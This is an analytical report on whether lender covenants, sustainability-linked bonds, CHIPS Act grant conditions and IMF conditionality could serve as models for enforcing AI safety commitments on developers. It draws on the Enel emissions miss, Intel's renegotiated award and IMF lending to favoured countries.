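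Such a lender benefits when AI developers keep expanding. If a developer paused training because its safeguards were not ready, and so rented fewer chips, the lender's risk would rise.

### Which terms survive when lenders compete

Lenders have accepted slightly more interest in return for giving up tests that protected their own money, so they would probably be even more willing to give up a term that mainly protected people outside the deal.

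But SpaceX's bridge loan does include terms that serve people outside the deal. It forbids SpaceX from using the money for business with parties under sanctions, and it has separate covenants against corruption. Banks insist on such terms because governments can punish them for financing sanctioned parties. A borrower gains little by going to another bank, since every large bank needs the same clause. Safety covenants might become equally routine if the law penalised banks for financing a developer that skipped required tests. Without such a law, a bank that asked for a safety covenant would risk losing the loan to a competitor.

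Lenders also tighten terms after losing money. In 2016 the clothing retailer J.Crew moved its brand name to a subsidiary beyond its lenders' reach, and lenders began asking for "J.Crew blockers", clauses that prevent this. 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) found that these blockers, and two others named after later disputes, were close to standard in American leveraged loans. Lenders had also reduced how much extra senior debt borrowers could take on, from 0.46 to 0.28 times yearly earnings. Other terms moved in borrowers' favour in the same six months, so this was not a general return to strict lending.

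The credit research company Octus reports that investors in Europe rejected clauses in 2025 that would have stopped lenders from banding together against a borrower. Investors can evidently coordinate when a term threatens their chances of being repaid. If an AI accident bankrupted a developer, lenders might start to demand a "blocker", a clause that forbids untested releases, but only after the harm had occurred. They would probably design it to prevent the losses they had just suffered.

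Lenders have recently become more demanding towards some data-centre projects. In October 2026, *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported that debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway came with high interest rates and a provision about credit ratings. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported that CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to make large concessions to its investors. Yet in December, *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* (Asthana, 2026) reported that competition to finance digital infrastructure was putting lenders' protections under pressure. These reports are compatible, because lenders can be strict with weak borrowers while competing to lend to strong ones.

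That pattern is a problem for AI safety because the borrowers that have to accept tougher terms are mostly builders and chip-rental companies, which do not decide when to release a model. Their lenders could require them to put a safety clause in the tenant's lease, but the builder usually needs that tenant, which may be Meta or Anthropic, to get the loan.

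## Loans and bonds whose interest rate depends on sustainability targets

Banks and bond investors sometimes accept terms that serve the public even when no law requires it. Since the late 2010s, they have lent companies hundreds of billions of dollars at interest rates that depend on targets such as lower carbon emissions. A borrower that misses its target usually pays more. The borrower can spend the money on anything, whereas the issuer of a green bond must spend it on environmental projects. These loans and bonds are the closest precedent for a lender's term on AI safety because, as with AI safety, most of the people who benefit from lower emissions are not parties to the contract.

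### How the interest rate changes

Enel, an Italian power company, sold one such bond in January 2024. FinancialReports, a service that republishes company filings, gives its main terms.

| Part | What it does | In the Enel bond |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Measures the borrower's performance | Grams of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) per kilowatt-hour generated |
| Target | Sets the level to reach | 125 grams or less |
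| Test date | Fixes when the result counts | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside verifier | Checks the borrower's figure | An external firm, which issues a report |
| Step-up | Raises the interest rate after a miss | 0.25 percentage points, from the first interest period after the report |

The bond has a second target, for the share of capital spending that EU rules class as sustainable, and the interest rate rises if the issuer misses either one. The increase is automatic, so investors don't have to decide how to respond, whereas a bank does when a borrower breaks a covenant.

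### What a step-up would cost an AI developer

Suppose a company misses its target when its $1 billion bond has four years left. A 0.25 percentage point increase in the interest rate would cost the company $2.5 million a year, or $10 million in total.

An AI developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it would earn back the whole penalty in under two hours. A developer that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones, so it would lose only the extra revenue the new model would bring in. If the new model would raise revenue by 10%, each day's delay would cost about $13.7 million in sales, more than four years of the higher interest.

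A 30-day delay would cost about $411 million in sales. The step-up on the $1 billion bond would have to be about 10 percentage points to match that, or the developer would need the usual 0.25-point step-up on about $41 billion of debt. A smaller penalty might be enough in practice, since not all of those sales would be profit and some customers would buy later, but the standard step-up is still far too small to influence a major release.

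Larger interest-rate step-ups exist, such as the four extra percentage points on notes that Anthropic issues to Broadcom during a "Breach Period". A safety step-up of that size would be large enough for a developer to take seriously, though the legal rule against penalties might limit how large the parties could make it.

### Enel's missed target

Enel did more than any other company to create the market for sustainability-linked bonds. It sold its first in September 2019 and had about €29.5 billion of them outstanding by early 2024. Ten of those bonds shared a target of no more than 148 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour in 2023.

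Enel's *Sustainability Report 2023* (2024) gave the result as 160 grams, which the accounting firm KPMG had checked. Emissions had fallen by 30% from 229 grams a year earlier, but not enough to meet the target. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. To save gas, Italy had required Enel's coal plants to run as much as possible until September 2023, and Spain had postponed the closure of a coal plant that Enel's subsidiary had wanted to shut in 2021. Enel said that without the crisis, emissions would have been well below 148 grams.

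Enel had to pay more interest on its bonds after missing a sustainability target. GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* (2024) put the extra cost at €25 million a year on €10.2 billion of bonds, or up to about €96 million in total if all of them stayed outstanding until maturity. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* put the total at roughly €83 million. The same miss raised the rate on a €13.5 billion credit line by only 0.05 percentage points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). That would add less than €7 million a year even if Enel borrowed the full amount.

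Investors were pleased. IPE, a magazine for pension funds, reported that the affected bonds beat Enel's other bonds by 0.59% on average after the announcement. Analysts at Sustainable Fitch took the miss as proof that the target had been ambitious. Erik Bennike of the Danish pension fund PensionDanmark called such misses a "proof of concept", but worried that companies might give up on targets that turned out to be unrealistic.

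The case shows that the mechanism works when a large borrower misses a target. It is much weaker evidence on whether a step-up changes a borrower's behavior, because governments had ordered the coal plants to keep running and no interest rate could have altered that. Some of the 30% fall also came from selling Enel's Russian business, which did not close its fossil-fuel plants, so the fall overstates the climate benefit.

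A year later, in 2024, Enel's emissions fell to 101 grams, easily meeting the target of 140 grams in five other bonds. They were also already below the 125 grams that the January 2024 bond requires by the end of 2026. That bond's spending target was low from the start. It required Enel to put more than 80% of its capital spending into sustainable activities, and Enel had already reached 84.8% the year before the target period began.

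In September 2025 Enel sold $4.5 billion of ordinary bonds and said it "no longer needs" debt linked to sustainability targets. It had once said all its future senior bonds would be sustainability-linked. Enel could drop that promise on its own, but it still owed the higher interest on the bonds it had already sold.

### Cheaper borrowing for making the promise

If investors accept a lower interest rate because a bond has a sustainability target, the company may save money overall even if it misses the target. Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, tested this by pairing 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same issuers. The paired bonds matched on features such as currency and seniority, and were as close as possible in issue date, maturity and size.

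The sustainability-linked bonds paid 0.09 percentage points less on average than conventional bonds. That difference was not statistically significant, but after Kölbel and Lambillon adjusted for credit risk and interest rates, it grew to 0.215 points and became significant. They estimated that the average issuer saved $7.1 million and risked a penalty of at most $4.1 million, so it could miss its target and still be at least $3 million better off.

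Companies got a bigger discount on their first such bond, but not on bonds with a bigger penalty. Kölbel and Lambillon think investors were paying for the label as a sign of commitment, without looking closely at the terms. The discount averaged 0.31 points in 2021, but there was no significant discount in the first half of 2022.

Lefournier (2023) argues in *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* that there should be no real discount, and that issuers cannot lower their cost of capital much by adjusting the step-up or its timing. Enel's head of finance disagreed, telling GlobalCapital that without some premium Enel would have been giving investors the step-up for nothing. The discount may have been real in 2021, but an AI developer shouldn't count on one now.

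### Late tests and early repayment

A borrower can also weaken the penalty by scheduling the test of whether it met its target late in the bond's life. Ul Haq and Doumbia (2022), in *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, a World Bank working paper, studied 208 bonds issued up to the end of 2021. On average, the test came 57% of the way through the bond's life when missing the target would raise the rate, compared with 36% when meeting it would lower the rate.

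Suppose a ten-year, $1 billion bond's interest rate rises by 0.25 percentage points if the company misses its target. If the target is tested 57% of the way through the bond's life, the company would pay the higher rate for 4.3 years, or about $10.8 million in extra interest. A test at 36% would mean 6.4 years and $16 million. Ul Haq and Doumbia also found that bonds with larger penalties had later tests, and that companies with high carbon emissions were more likely to choose late dates.

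The other loophole is a call option, which lets the issuer repay the bond early. An issuer that expects to miss its target can repay around the test date and avoid most or all of the extra interest. Bonds with step-ups were more likely to have call options of this kind, and the charge for using them was lower than average.

Some issuers went further and added clauses that let them adjust their targets after selling the bond, according to InvestmentNews' *ESG-linked bonds add clauses that let them escape financial penalties* (2023). These clauses create the same problem as the phrase "as amended from time to time", though investors had presumably read the contracts.

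### Whether borrowers do better afterwards

Most of the evidence suggests that banks make these loans to companies that were already doing well on sustainability, and that the loans change them little. In *ESG Lending*, Kim, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared borrowers' environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores before and after loans made worldwide from 2016 to 2021, with similar companies as a control. Borrowers started with better scores than other companies, but their scores did not improve after the loans.

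The results depended on disclosure. About 37% of the loans had no public, measurable indicator or no public account of how it affected the loan's terms. The scores of borrowers with these opaque loans fell significantly afterwards, while more open borrowers kept their good scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that open borrowers use the loans to certify what they already do, and that the others are greenwashing, or buying a green reputation they have not earned. Both groups paid for the label, mainly in fees. The opaque borrowers were also less likely to draw on their credit lines, so the step-up applied to little debt. A safety-linked credit line would have the same problem if the AI developer never drew on it.

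A newer study, *Do sustainable loans deliver?* (de Novellis, Perdichizzi and Stella, 2026), tracked borrowers' emissions for three years after 196 sustainability-linked loans made between 2018 and 2022. It found no significant effect on emissions, even where the contract had clear environmental indicators, although clear indicators were associated with better environmental ratings. Green loans, which restrict how the borrower spends the money, were associated with large cuts in emissions, but the sample contained only 30 of them.

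A more positive 2023 study by Dursun-de Neef and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that European borrowers' ESG performance improved after they took sustainability-linked loans. Gibbon (2025), in *Do green and sustainability-linked bank loans enable green innovation?*, found falling emissions in a sample that included 1,687 sustainability-linked borrowers, but those companies had set their targets before they took the loans and may have cut emissions anyway. *When Sustainability Is Selected, Not Induced* (2026) similarly finds that these borrowers default less often largely because banks picked safer companies to begin with.

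A safety-linked loan would probably attract the same kind of borrower, a developer that already waits for evaluators. The loan could still be useful if it made a good practice harder to abandon later, which a voluntary safety framework does not do. But it would do little about the developers that cause the most concern, because they would not apply for one.

### A shrinking market

Companies sold between $96 billion and $123 billion of sustainability-linked bonds in 2021, the peak year, depending on the estimate. Sales fell another 24% in 2025 and made up only 3% of the market for bonds with a green, social or similar label, according to ISS-Corporate's *January 2026* (2026).

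The loan market is larger but also shrinking. In *Sustainable Lending Weathers Market Slowdown*, the Loan Market Association, a trade body, counted $749 billion of sustainable loans in 2025. Sustainability-linked loans made up 52% of that, or about $390 billion, down $279 billion from the year before. The association suggests that fear of greenwashing accusations, and of the embarrassment of missing a target, may have put some borrowers off.

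In the United States, companies have been removing sustainability-linked terms from existing loans. Barbati (2026), in *Global Sustainable Finance*, reports that Oncor, Dominion Energy, Micron and CBRE removed sustainability targets from their credit agreements in 2025, and that Ford removed sustainability-linked pricing from $18 billion of credit lines in April 2026. Barbati attributes the removals to the extra reporting, doubts about the benefits and a political climate that had turned against ESG. An automatic step-up in the interest rate applies only while it stays in the contract, and lenders with little at stake in a target will let the borrower delete it.

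### What can be said for automatic penalties

Critics complain that step-ups are too small to matter and targets too easy to miss, a view set out in GlobalCapital's *Only investors, not issuers, can save sustainability-linked bonds*. Thomä replies in *Jakob Thomä… in defence of sustainability-linked bonds* that three bonds had already missed their targets, and that if free-riding were so easy, more companies would do it and fewer would fail. Since then, Air France-KLM and the hotel group Accor have had to pay investors after missing emissions targets, according to Sustainable Investor's *Missed targets show a debt market in transition*. So some targets are hard to meet, but the step-ups are still small, and Thomä's reply does not answer that criticism.

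Another objection is that investors gain when the borrower fails. Enel's bondholders made money because Enel emitted more than it had promised, which is an odd result for an environmental investment. For a safety term, though, this incentive is useful. A lender that gets nothing from enforcing a ban on early release has little reason to challenge a profitable developer, whereas a bondholder who is owed another 0.25% would have to give up money to excuse the borrower. Thousands of bondholders are also hard to persuade, so enforcement doesn't depend on the courage of one bank manager.

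The parties could send the extra interest to a fund for safety research instead of to the lender, so that nobody in the deal profits when the developer misses a target. But the lender would then have no reason to object if the developer asked to remove the term.

Bad publicity from missing a target may hurt a borrower more than the extra interest. When Enel missed its target, the news reached investors around the world, even though the company disclosed it inside a 500-page report. Publicity is a weaker deterrent for loans, whose terms are often secret, and it depends on the borrower reporting its results. GlobalCapital's *SLBs are missing targets* (2023) described the Peruvian company San Miguel Industrias, which had published very little about its progress on a $380 million bond. A loan tied to AI safety targets should therefore treat a failure to report as a missed target.

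### What an AI version could measure

Emissions are fairly easy to measure because there are published rules for counting them and firms that check the result. AI safety has no single equivalent measure, and each candidate can be gamed.

| Indicator | Main attraction | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major releases on which an agreed evaluator reported 60 days earlier | Dates are easy to check | Call a new model a minor update, or give the evaluator poor access |
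| Share of dangerous requests that a model refuses in a set test | Measures the safeguards themselves | Train the model on the test, or loosen the safeguards afterwards |
| Number of serious safety incidents | Concerns real events | Look for fewer incidents, or classify them as minor |
| Share of research spending that goes to safety | Auditors can check the total | Relabel ordinary product work as safety research |
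| Result of an outside break-in test on the systems holding model weights | Tests real defences | Prepare specially for a test announced in advance |
| An outside organisation's safety rating | Covers many practices at once | Improve whatever the raters can see |

An incident count is probably the worst choice, because a developer that reported incidents honestly would pay more interest than one that hid them. Ratings look little better, because de Novellis and colleagues found that clear indicators were associated with higher ratings but not with lower emissions. A spending target could easily have the same problem as Enel's target and be set below what the company already spends.

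The evaluator's report is the best candidate. The contract could define a major release by the computing power used in training, which is harder to dispute than a product name, and could include models the developer uses only in-house. The contract should also cover affiliates. Otherwise, a developer could improve its record by moving a project to a sister company, much as Enel's figure improved when it sold its Russian plants. The lenders should choose the evaluator, and the evaluator should confirm that it had the access it needed.

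An AI developer's safety target would also have to be tested much sooner than the targets in most bonds. Enel announced its 2023 target in November 2020, whereas Anthropic adopted four versions of its safety policy in the first five months of 2026. Testing each release separately would avoid a distant deadline and leave the developer no time to repay the debt after missing a target but before the penalty applied.

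Even a well-designed step-up only charges the developer more interest for missing a target and does not forbid missing it. That is acceptable when a report arrives two weeks late, but it is a poor way to deal with a model that the evaluator has found dangerous, because a rich enough developer could pay the extra interest and release the model anyway. For that case, the contract would need to ban the release outright, and someone would have to be willing to enforce the ban.

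## CHIPS Act awards and the rewriting of Intel's

A government that pays a company to do something for the public has a more direct reason to care whether the company does it than a bank that ties its interest rate to a public goal, because the bank still mainly wants its money back. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing in the United States. The department used **conditionality**, releasing money only if the recipient met stated conditions. Intel signed one of the largest awards in November 2024. Nine months later, the department dropped most of Intel's conditions and took shares in the company.

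### The award as a contract

Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) offered the company up to $7.865 billion. The main amounts were $3.94 billion for plants in Arizona, $1.86 billion for Oregon, $1.5 billion for a new plant in Ohio and $500 million for New Mexico.

Intel received no money at signing. Before each payment, it had to reach a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment, producing wafers or winning an outside customer, according to Tech Monitor. It then had to show invoices for money it had already spent. Commerce paid only when it was satisfied that Intel had met the conditions.

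The Act itself bars recipients from greatly expanding chip-making in countries such as China and from doing certain joint research with restricted foreign entities. In its 2023 call for applications, Commerce also required any company seeking more than $150 million to submit a childcare plan for its workers. Intel also agreed to share unexpectedly high profits from its Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico plants, up to 75% of the grants it had received for each site. If Commerce had paid those grants in full, it could have recovered at most about $4.5 billion this way.

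Commerce was well placed to detect a breach. Its officials, its inspector general and Congress's auditors could inspect the plants and accounts, though Intel could withhold manufacturing recipes and trade secrets unrelated to the projects. An AI developer would want a similar exception for its model weights, and could have one while still letting inspectors see its safety tests.

Commerce's remedies ranged from demanding a corrective plan or withholding a payment to suspending the award, reclaiming money or rejecting Intel's future applications. If a plant missed its final completion deadline but Intel was expected to finish within a year, Commerce could reclaim at most 20% of what it had paid, which would be $300 million on a fully paid Ohio grant. Commerce could move that deadline only by following a procedure in the Act that involves notifying Congress. A safety covenant could also require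 the two parties to notify an outside body before moving a deadline, so that they could not quietly excuse a breach.

The contract also protected Intel. A formal dispute would suspend most remedies for up to 180 days, and Intel could not owe more than it had received, except in cases of fraud and for some claims by outsiders.

### The delays in Ohio

When Intel announced the Ohio project in January 2022, it expected to start production there in 2025. In February 2025 it moved completion of the first plant to 2030, and in July it said it would slow construction further.

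These delays did not automatically break the contract. Intel had promised only "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach each milestone by its expected date, and the government could reclaim money for lateness only after the final deadline. Until then, the main penalty for being late was that Intel could not collect the next payment.

That protects taxpayers from paying for an unbuilt factory, but it gives a struggling company the least money when it needs it most. Intel lost $2.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025, and ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025) called it doubtful that Intel could keep meeting the terms without help.

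### How the government got its shares

Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration put the rest on hold to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). On 7 August President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan met Trump four days later, and Trump said afterwards he had used the meeting to ask for 10% of the company.

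According to court documents reported by WIRED, David Shapiro, a Commerce lawyer, then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes described the economic terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

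Intel's contract gave it little protection against this pressure. It barred Intel from claiming indirect losses, such as the cost of a project that stalled because a payment was late. Suing would also have meant fighting a government that had many other ways to hurt a chip company. Deccan Herald lists sales restrictions and threats of high tariffs among the tactics the administration had used on the industry.

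There were also limits on how much pressure the government could put on Intel. Intel describes itself as the only company that both develops leading-edge manufacturing technology and mass-produces leading-edge logic chips in the United States. It also had a $3.2 billion award under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. If Commerce had reclaimed its grants and bankrupted Intel, it would have destroyed the manufacturing it was paying for, a problem the International Monetary Fund also faces when it lends to strategically important countries. Delaying payment was a much more credible threat, because Commerce could release the money as soon as Intel agreed.

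Intel's filings on the deal mention no finding that it had broken the 2024 agreement. But the administration had changed, and the government's priorities had changed with it. According to 凤凰网's *不要以为这是谈判”，美媒曝光特朗普政府入股英特尔内幕* (2026), a former Commerce official told WIRED that the overriding question had become whether a company would pay the government back in cash, and that jobs and American competitiveness no longer counted as measures of success.

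Commerce has changed other awards without finding that a recipient broke its promises. In December 2024 the Biden administration gave Samsung up to $4.745 billion, down from a proposed $6.4 billion, after Samsung reduced its investment plans in Texas. The two sides had not yet signed a final contract, so the reduction was not a penalty for breaching one. In August 2025 the Trump administration moved to take back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a nonprofit created to run a national chip research centre. It argued that the previous administration had set Natcast up unlawfully, not that Natcast had missed a target.

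### What Commerce dropped and kept

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August announced the share agreement, and its *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August set out the changes to the award.

| Term | November 2024 | After 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | In stages, as Intel reached milestones | The remaining $5.695 billion at once, after Intel certified that it had spent at least $7.865 billion on the projects |
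| Profit-sharing | Above set thresholds at three sites | Dropped |
| Workforce policies | Set out in the contract | Only what the law requires |
| Change of control | Broad limits, with exceptions | Limits only on prohibited buyers and "foreign entities of concern" |
| Chip-making and research with countries such as China | Restricted | Restricted |
| Grant money for dividends or share buybacks | Forbidden | Forbidden |

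Commerce may still reclaim some or all of the money if Intel breaks one of the remaining rules, but none of those Intel lists requires it to finish the Ohio plant.

The China restrictions and the limits on using the money survived because they are in the Act. Commerce needed only to sign an amendment with Intel to remove most of the terms it had added itself. A government that wants a safety condition to outlast a change of administration should therefore put it in a statute rather than only in a contract.

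In return, Intel agreed to issue up to 433.3 million shares, 9.9% of its fully diluted stock. Commerce received 274.6 million immediately. A third party holds the other 158.7 million in escrow until the government makes its Secure Enclave payments.

Commerce also received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips, falls below 51% within five years. At the late November 2026 share price of $57.40, using the warrants would give the government a gain of about $9 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders.

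That is a far stronger deterrent than the extra interest Enel paid for missing its emissions target. An AI developer could give a counterparty similar warrants, exercisable if the developer released a model before an evaluator had reported. The penalty would grow with the company's value, so a developer could not outgrow it as easily as a fixed fee. Like a step-up in interest, though, the warrants would leave the model on the market.

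### Value for taxpayers, or conditions for sale

The government has done very well financially so far. It paid an average of $20.47 a share, about 20% below the market price, with money it had already promised to Intel. TechSpot valued the full stake at close to $25 billion in late November 2026. The 274.6 million shares Commerce received at the start account for about $15.8 billion of that. That portion alone is more than three times the most Commerce could have earned from profit-sharing.

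Defenders of the deal can also argue that the dropped conditions were of little use, because milestones could not make a company with heavy losses build faster, and that the cash may have helped Intel keep going. By January 2026 Intel was making its most advanced chips in high volume in Arizona and Oregon, which was one of the grants' aims.

However, taxpayers could have lost money on the shares, and still could. In late October 2026, Intel's stock had its worst day since 1974. Congress also did not pass the Act to profit from shares. The original award paid Intel for finished work at named sites, while the new one paid it $5.695 billion without requiring it to build anything more with the money.

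Commerce could in principle have taken shares and kept the milestones. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. If so, the government bought its stake partly by giving up public conditions. The profit went to taxpayers in general, while the people who lost most were those who would have benefited from the Ohio milestones or the workforce policies. Commerce was supposed to enforce those terms on their behalf, and they had no say when it agreed to remove them.

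### The shareholder lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, has brought the only known legal challenge from inside the company, over what its shareholders gave up. He is suing Intel's directors, the Commerce Department and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, and alleges that the board "caved to the government's extortion". The case reached the federal court in Delaware in April 2026, and in May the defendants asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss it, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). A hearing is due on 10 December.

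Lutnick complicated the extortion claim in August 2025 when he said that Tan had earlier told him he did not want the grants, though neither man explained why. If Lutnick's account is true, Intel may have worried less about losing the grants than about the administration's other powers.

The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the share deal. Taylor-Kale (2026), a former Pentagon official, disagrees in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, arguing that Congress has let only a few agencies take equity and that the administration has made about 30 such deals under laws meant for grants, loans and other incentives. But Taylor-Kale thinks public shareholdings could be useful if Congress set clear rules, including protections against conflicts of interest.

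Intel warned investors that a court or Congress could later find the deal unauthorised or void. A court that cancelled the deal would have to decide whether the old milestones and profit-sharing came back into force after Intel had received the money.

### Enforcing against a company the government owns

Commerce now both holds Intel's shares and decides whether to act if Intel breaks the remaining rules. Suppose it demanded $1 billion back because Intel had expanded a plant in China. If the news reduced Intel's share price by more than about 4%, the government's $25 billion stake would lose more than the $1 billion recovered. Officials may well enforce the rule anyway, since they care about China for other reasons, but they would have to explain the loss to a president who had called the stake a great deal.

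The conflict is stronger if the government plans to sell its shares, because a finding of breach shortly before a sale would lower the price. Commerce had to keep the shares for a year, and since late August 2026 it has been free to sell them in large public offerings.

Owning shares also changes which of Intel's decisions benefit the government financially. Under the 2024 award, Intel received money for building in Ohio. A share's value depends on Intel's total expected profits, so if cancelling the Ohio plant would raise them, the government would gain as a shareholder but lose the factory it had wanted.

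The stake gives Commerce little direct control over Intel, because Commerce must generally vote as Intel's board recommends, except on matters such as a breach of the share agreement or a threat to Intel's relationship with the government. Its main influence still comes from the governmental powers it had before it owned shares.

The escrow terms create an even odder incentive. If the government has not made all its Secure Enclave payments when the programme ends, it still receives half of the remaining escrowed shares for free, whatever the reason for the shortfall. At $25 a share, roughly the price when the deal was signed, the government would have gained about $0.8 billion on those shares by paying in full and about $2 billion by paying nothing. Paying in full is more profitable only if the share price is above $40. The contract should not have made withholding payment profitable, although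 the government is unlikely to do it for this reason because the military wants the chips.

A government that took shares in an AI developer would have the same conflict if the developer released a profitable model without the required tests. The government could limit this conflict by having one agency hold the shares and another enforce the safety conditions, with a statute that barred the shareholding agency from waiving them.

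## IMF lending to strategically important countries

The Commerce Department could hardly punish Intel without damaging the chip production it was paying for. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments running short of foreign currency, has had a similar problem for decades with countries its main shareholders do not want to see fail. The IMF now publishes most of its loan conditions, so researchers have been able to test whether important borrowers get easier treatment.

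### How an IMF programme works

The borrowing government sets out its promised policies in a letter of intent, and the IMF pays most of the loan in instalments. The IMF's Executive Board regularly reviews whether the programme is on track. The IMF uses four kinds of condition.

| Condition | Example | If the country misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior action | Pass a tax law before the board meets | The board does not approve the loan or complete the review |
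| Quantitative performance criterion | Keep foreign reserves above a set level | The country needs a waiver to get the next instalment |
| Indicative target | Keep unpaid government bills below a set level | No waiver needed, but the board takes it into account |
| Structural benchmark | Reform a state-owned company | No waiver needed, but the board takes it into account |

The IMF's board can waive a missed target only if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was small or temporary, or because the government is correcting it. Even a large miss can therefore be waived if the board believes the government's new plan will work.

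IMF payments to a country stop when it misses a performance criterion unless the IMF's board decides to continue them, whereas a bank usually has to act to stop a company's loan after the company breaks a covenant.

A country's votes on the board depend mainly on how much money it contributes. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the rich countries together have a majority. The American share is enough to veto a few major decisions but not waivers, so American influence over a particular loan is mostly informal. An early draft of Dreher and Jensen's *Independent Actor or Agent* (2007) explains that the board usually accepts loan proposals without a formal vote. However, IMF staff know which countries would win a vote and may design the loan's terms to suit them.

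The IMF's guidelines call for "uniform treatment of members". But in 2002 the IMF acknowledged that loose interpretation had greatly weakened some of its guidance, including the guidance on waivers.

### Who gets back on track sooner

*The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) used monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000 to measure how long the IMF suspended lending to countries that broke its loan conditions. Suspensions were much shorter for countries with ties to powerful states. Membership of the CFA franc zone, whose currency France guaranteed, shortened a suspension by almost 17 months on Stone's best estimate, and membership of the Commonwealth shortened it by a year. Going from the least American aid to the most cut the average suspension from almost 24 months to less than six. These estimates account for differences in economic policy and domestic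 politics, but they are imprecise (the Commonwealth effect could be anything from two weeks to two years).

A sharp fall in a country's reserves made a suspension more likely but did not affect how long it lasted. Stone concludes that the IMF suspends programmes according to technical rules, but that the timing of their restart depends on politics.

Stone's explanation is that the IMF protects its reputation by enforcing conditions on any country, but has more to lose by punishing one its shareholders care about. It would do better if it could commit in advance to treating every borrower strictly, but its shareholders are tempted to intervene once a favoured country breaks its conditions. Favoured countries apparently expected this, because they broke their conditions more often and so had more suspensions, though shorter ones. An AI developer might likewise take safety covenants less seriously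 if it knew its backers would lose too much by punishing it.

The World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, shows a similar pattern. In *The Political Economy of Conditionality* (2009), Kilby studied its payments to 97 countries that had loans tied to economic reforms between 1984 and 2005. He counted a country as a friend of the United States if it voted with Washington more often on the UN votes that the State Department called important than on UN votes in general. For other countries, a 20-percentage-point rise in inflation was associated with about $16 million less in World Bank payments that year, from a typical level of $119 million, while friends' payments had no significant link to inflation.

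Kilby could not see the conditions in individual loans, so the study used inflation and exchange rates as proxies for compliance. Friends also made up 87% of the observations, so the evidence of strict enforcement comes from the other 13%. But the pattern did not appear when countries had only project loans, which carry few policy conditions. This makes it more likely that the World Bank was enforcing its conditions selectively.

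### Fewer conditions from the start

A lender can also favour a borrower by setting fewer conditions at the outset. Dreher and Jensen counted the conditions in 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003, and found fewer in those from countries that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly. In the early draft of their paper, a country that always voted with the United States would get about three fewer conditions than one that never did, compared with an average of more than 22. Few countries change their votes that much, so the realistic effect is smaller. The effect came from structural benchmarks, and they found none on the number of performance criteria, which matter most for receiving the loan money.

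It is hard to know whether politics caused any of these differences. Strategically important countries may have better officials or different economic problems. Comparing the same country over time removes the differences that never change, but a new government might align itself with the United States and begin market reforms in the same year. It would then vote with the United States more often and need fewer conditions, even if the IMF was not favouring it. More recent research has also found that the evidence for American dominance of the IMF depends heavily on using General Assembly votes to measure a country's importance.

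Temporary seats on the UN Security Council help with this problem. Ten countries hold them for two years at a time and cannot serve consecutive terms. Each region usually agrees on its candidates in advance, often by taking turns, so a country's time on the council has little to do with the state of its economy. If a country gets easier IMF loan terms while it holds a seat than at other times, its vote on sanctions and wars is a likely reason.

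*Politics and IMF Conditionality* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2013) examined as many as 314 IMF programmes in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. UN Security Council members had an average of 6.6 conditions per quarter, compared with 8.3 for other borrowers. After adjusting for debts, reserves, loan size, American aid and fixed differences between countries, the study estimated a reduction of about 30%. The evidence that members' conditions covered fewer policy areas was much weaker. The number of conditions also doesn't measure how hard each one was to meet.

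Regional powers such as Brazil and Japan win Council seats more often, so the seats are not completely random. Individual cases can also mislead. Dreher and colleagues cite Kenya, which had two conditions per quarter in a programme that overlapped with its Council term and between 3.75 and 5.25 in its other programmes. But that programme began in March 1996, and the UN elected Kenya in October, so the IMF had set the initial terms before Kenya won the seat.

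In later work on UN Security Council votes between 1960 and 2015, Dreher and co-authors found that close American allies that voted with the United States got more aid directly from Washington, while less friendly countries that did so got IMF loans. The IMF may therefore give Washington a way to reward governments that American voters would not want to help openly.

### Argentina since 2018

In June 2018 the IMF agreed to lend Argentina $50 billion, and by October it had raised the total to about $57 billion, the largest loan in its history. President Trump publicly supported Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri. In August 2019 Macri did badly in a primary election and the peso collapsed. The IMF then withheld the next instalment of about $5.4 billion, which shows that it can stop lending even to its largest borrower, but it had already paid out about $44 billion, more than three-quarters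 of the loan.

Argentina could not repay on schedule. In March 2022 the IMF agreed to lend it another $44 billion, mainly so that it could pay back the first loan. *IMF concern for reputation* lists this practice, known as "defensive lending", as one reason the IMF's threat to cut off a borrower is not credible. In such cases the IMF makes new loans because it would lose a great deal if the borrower defaulted.

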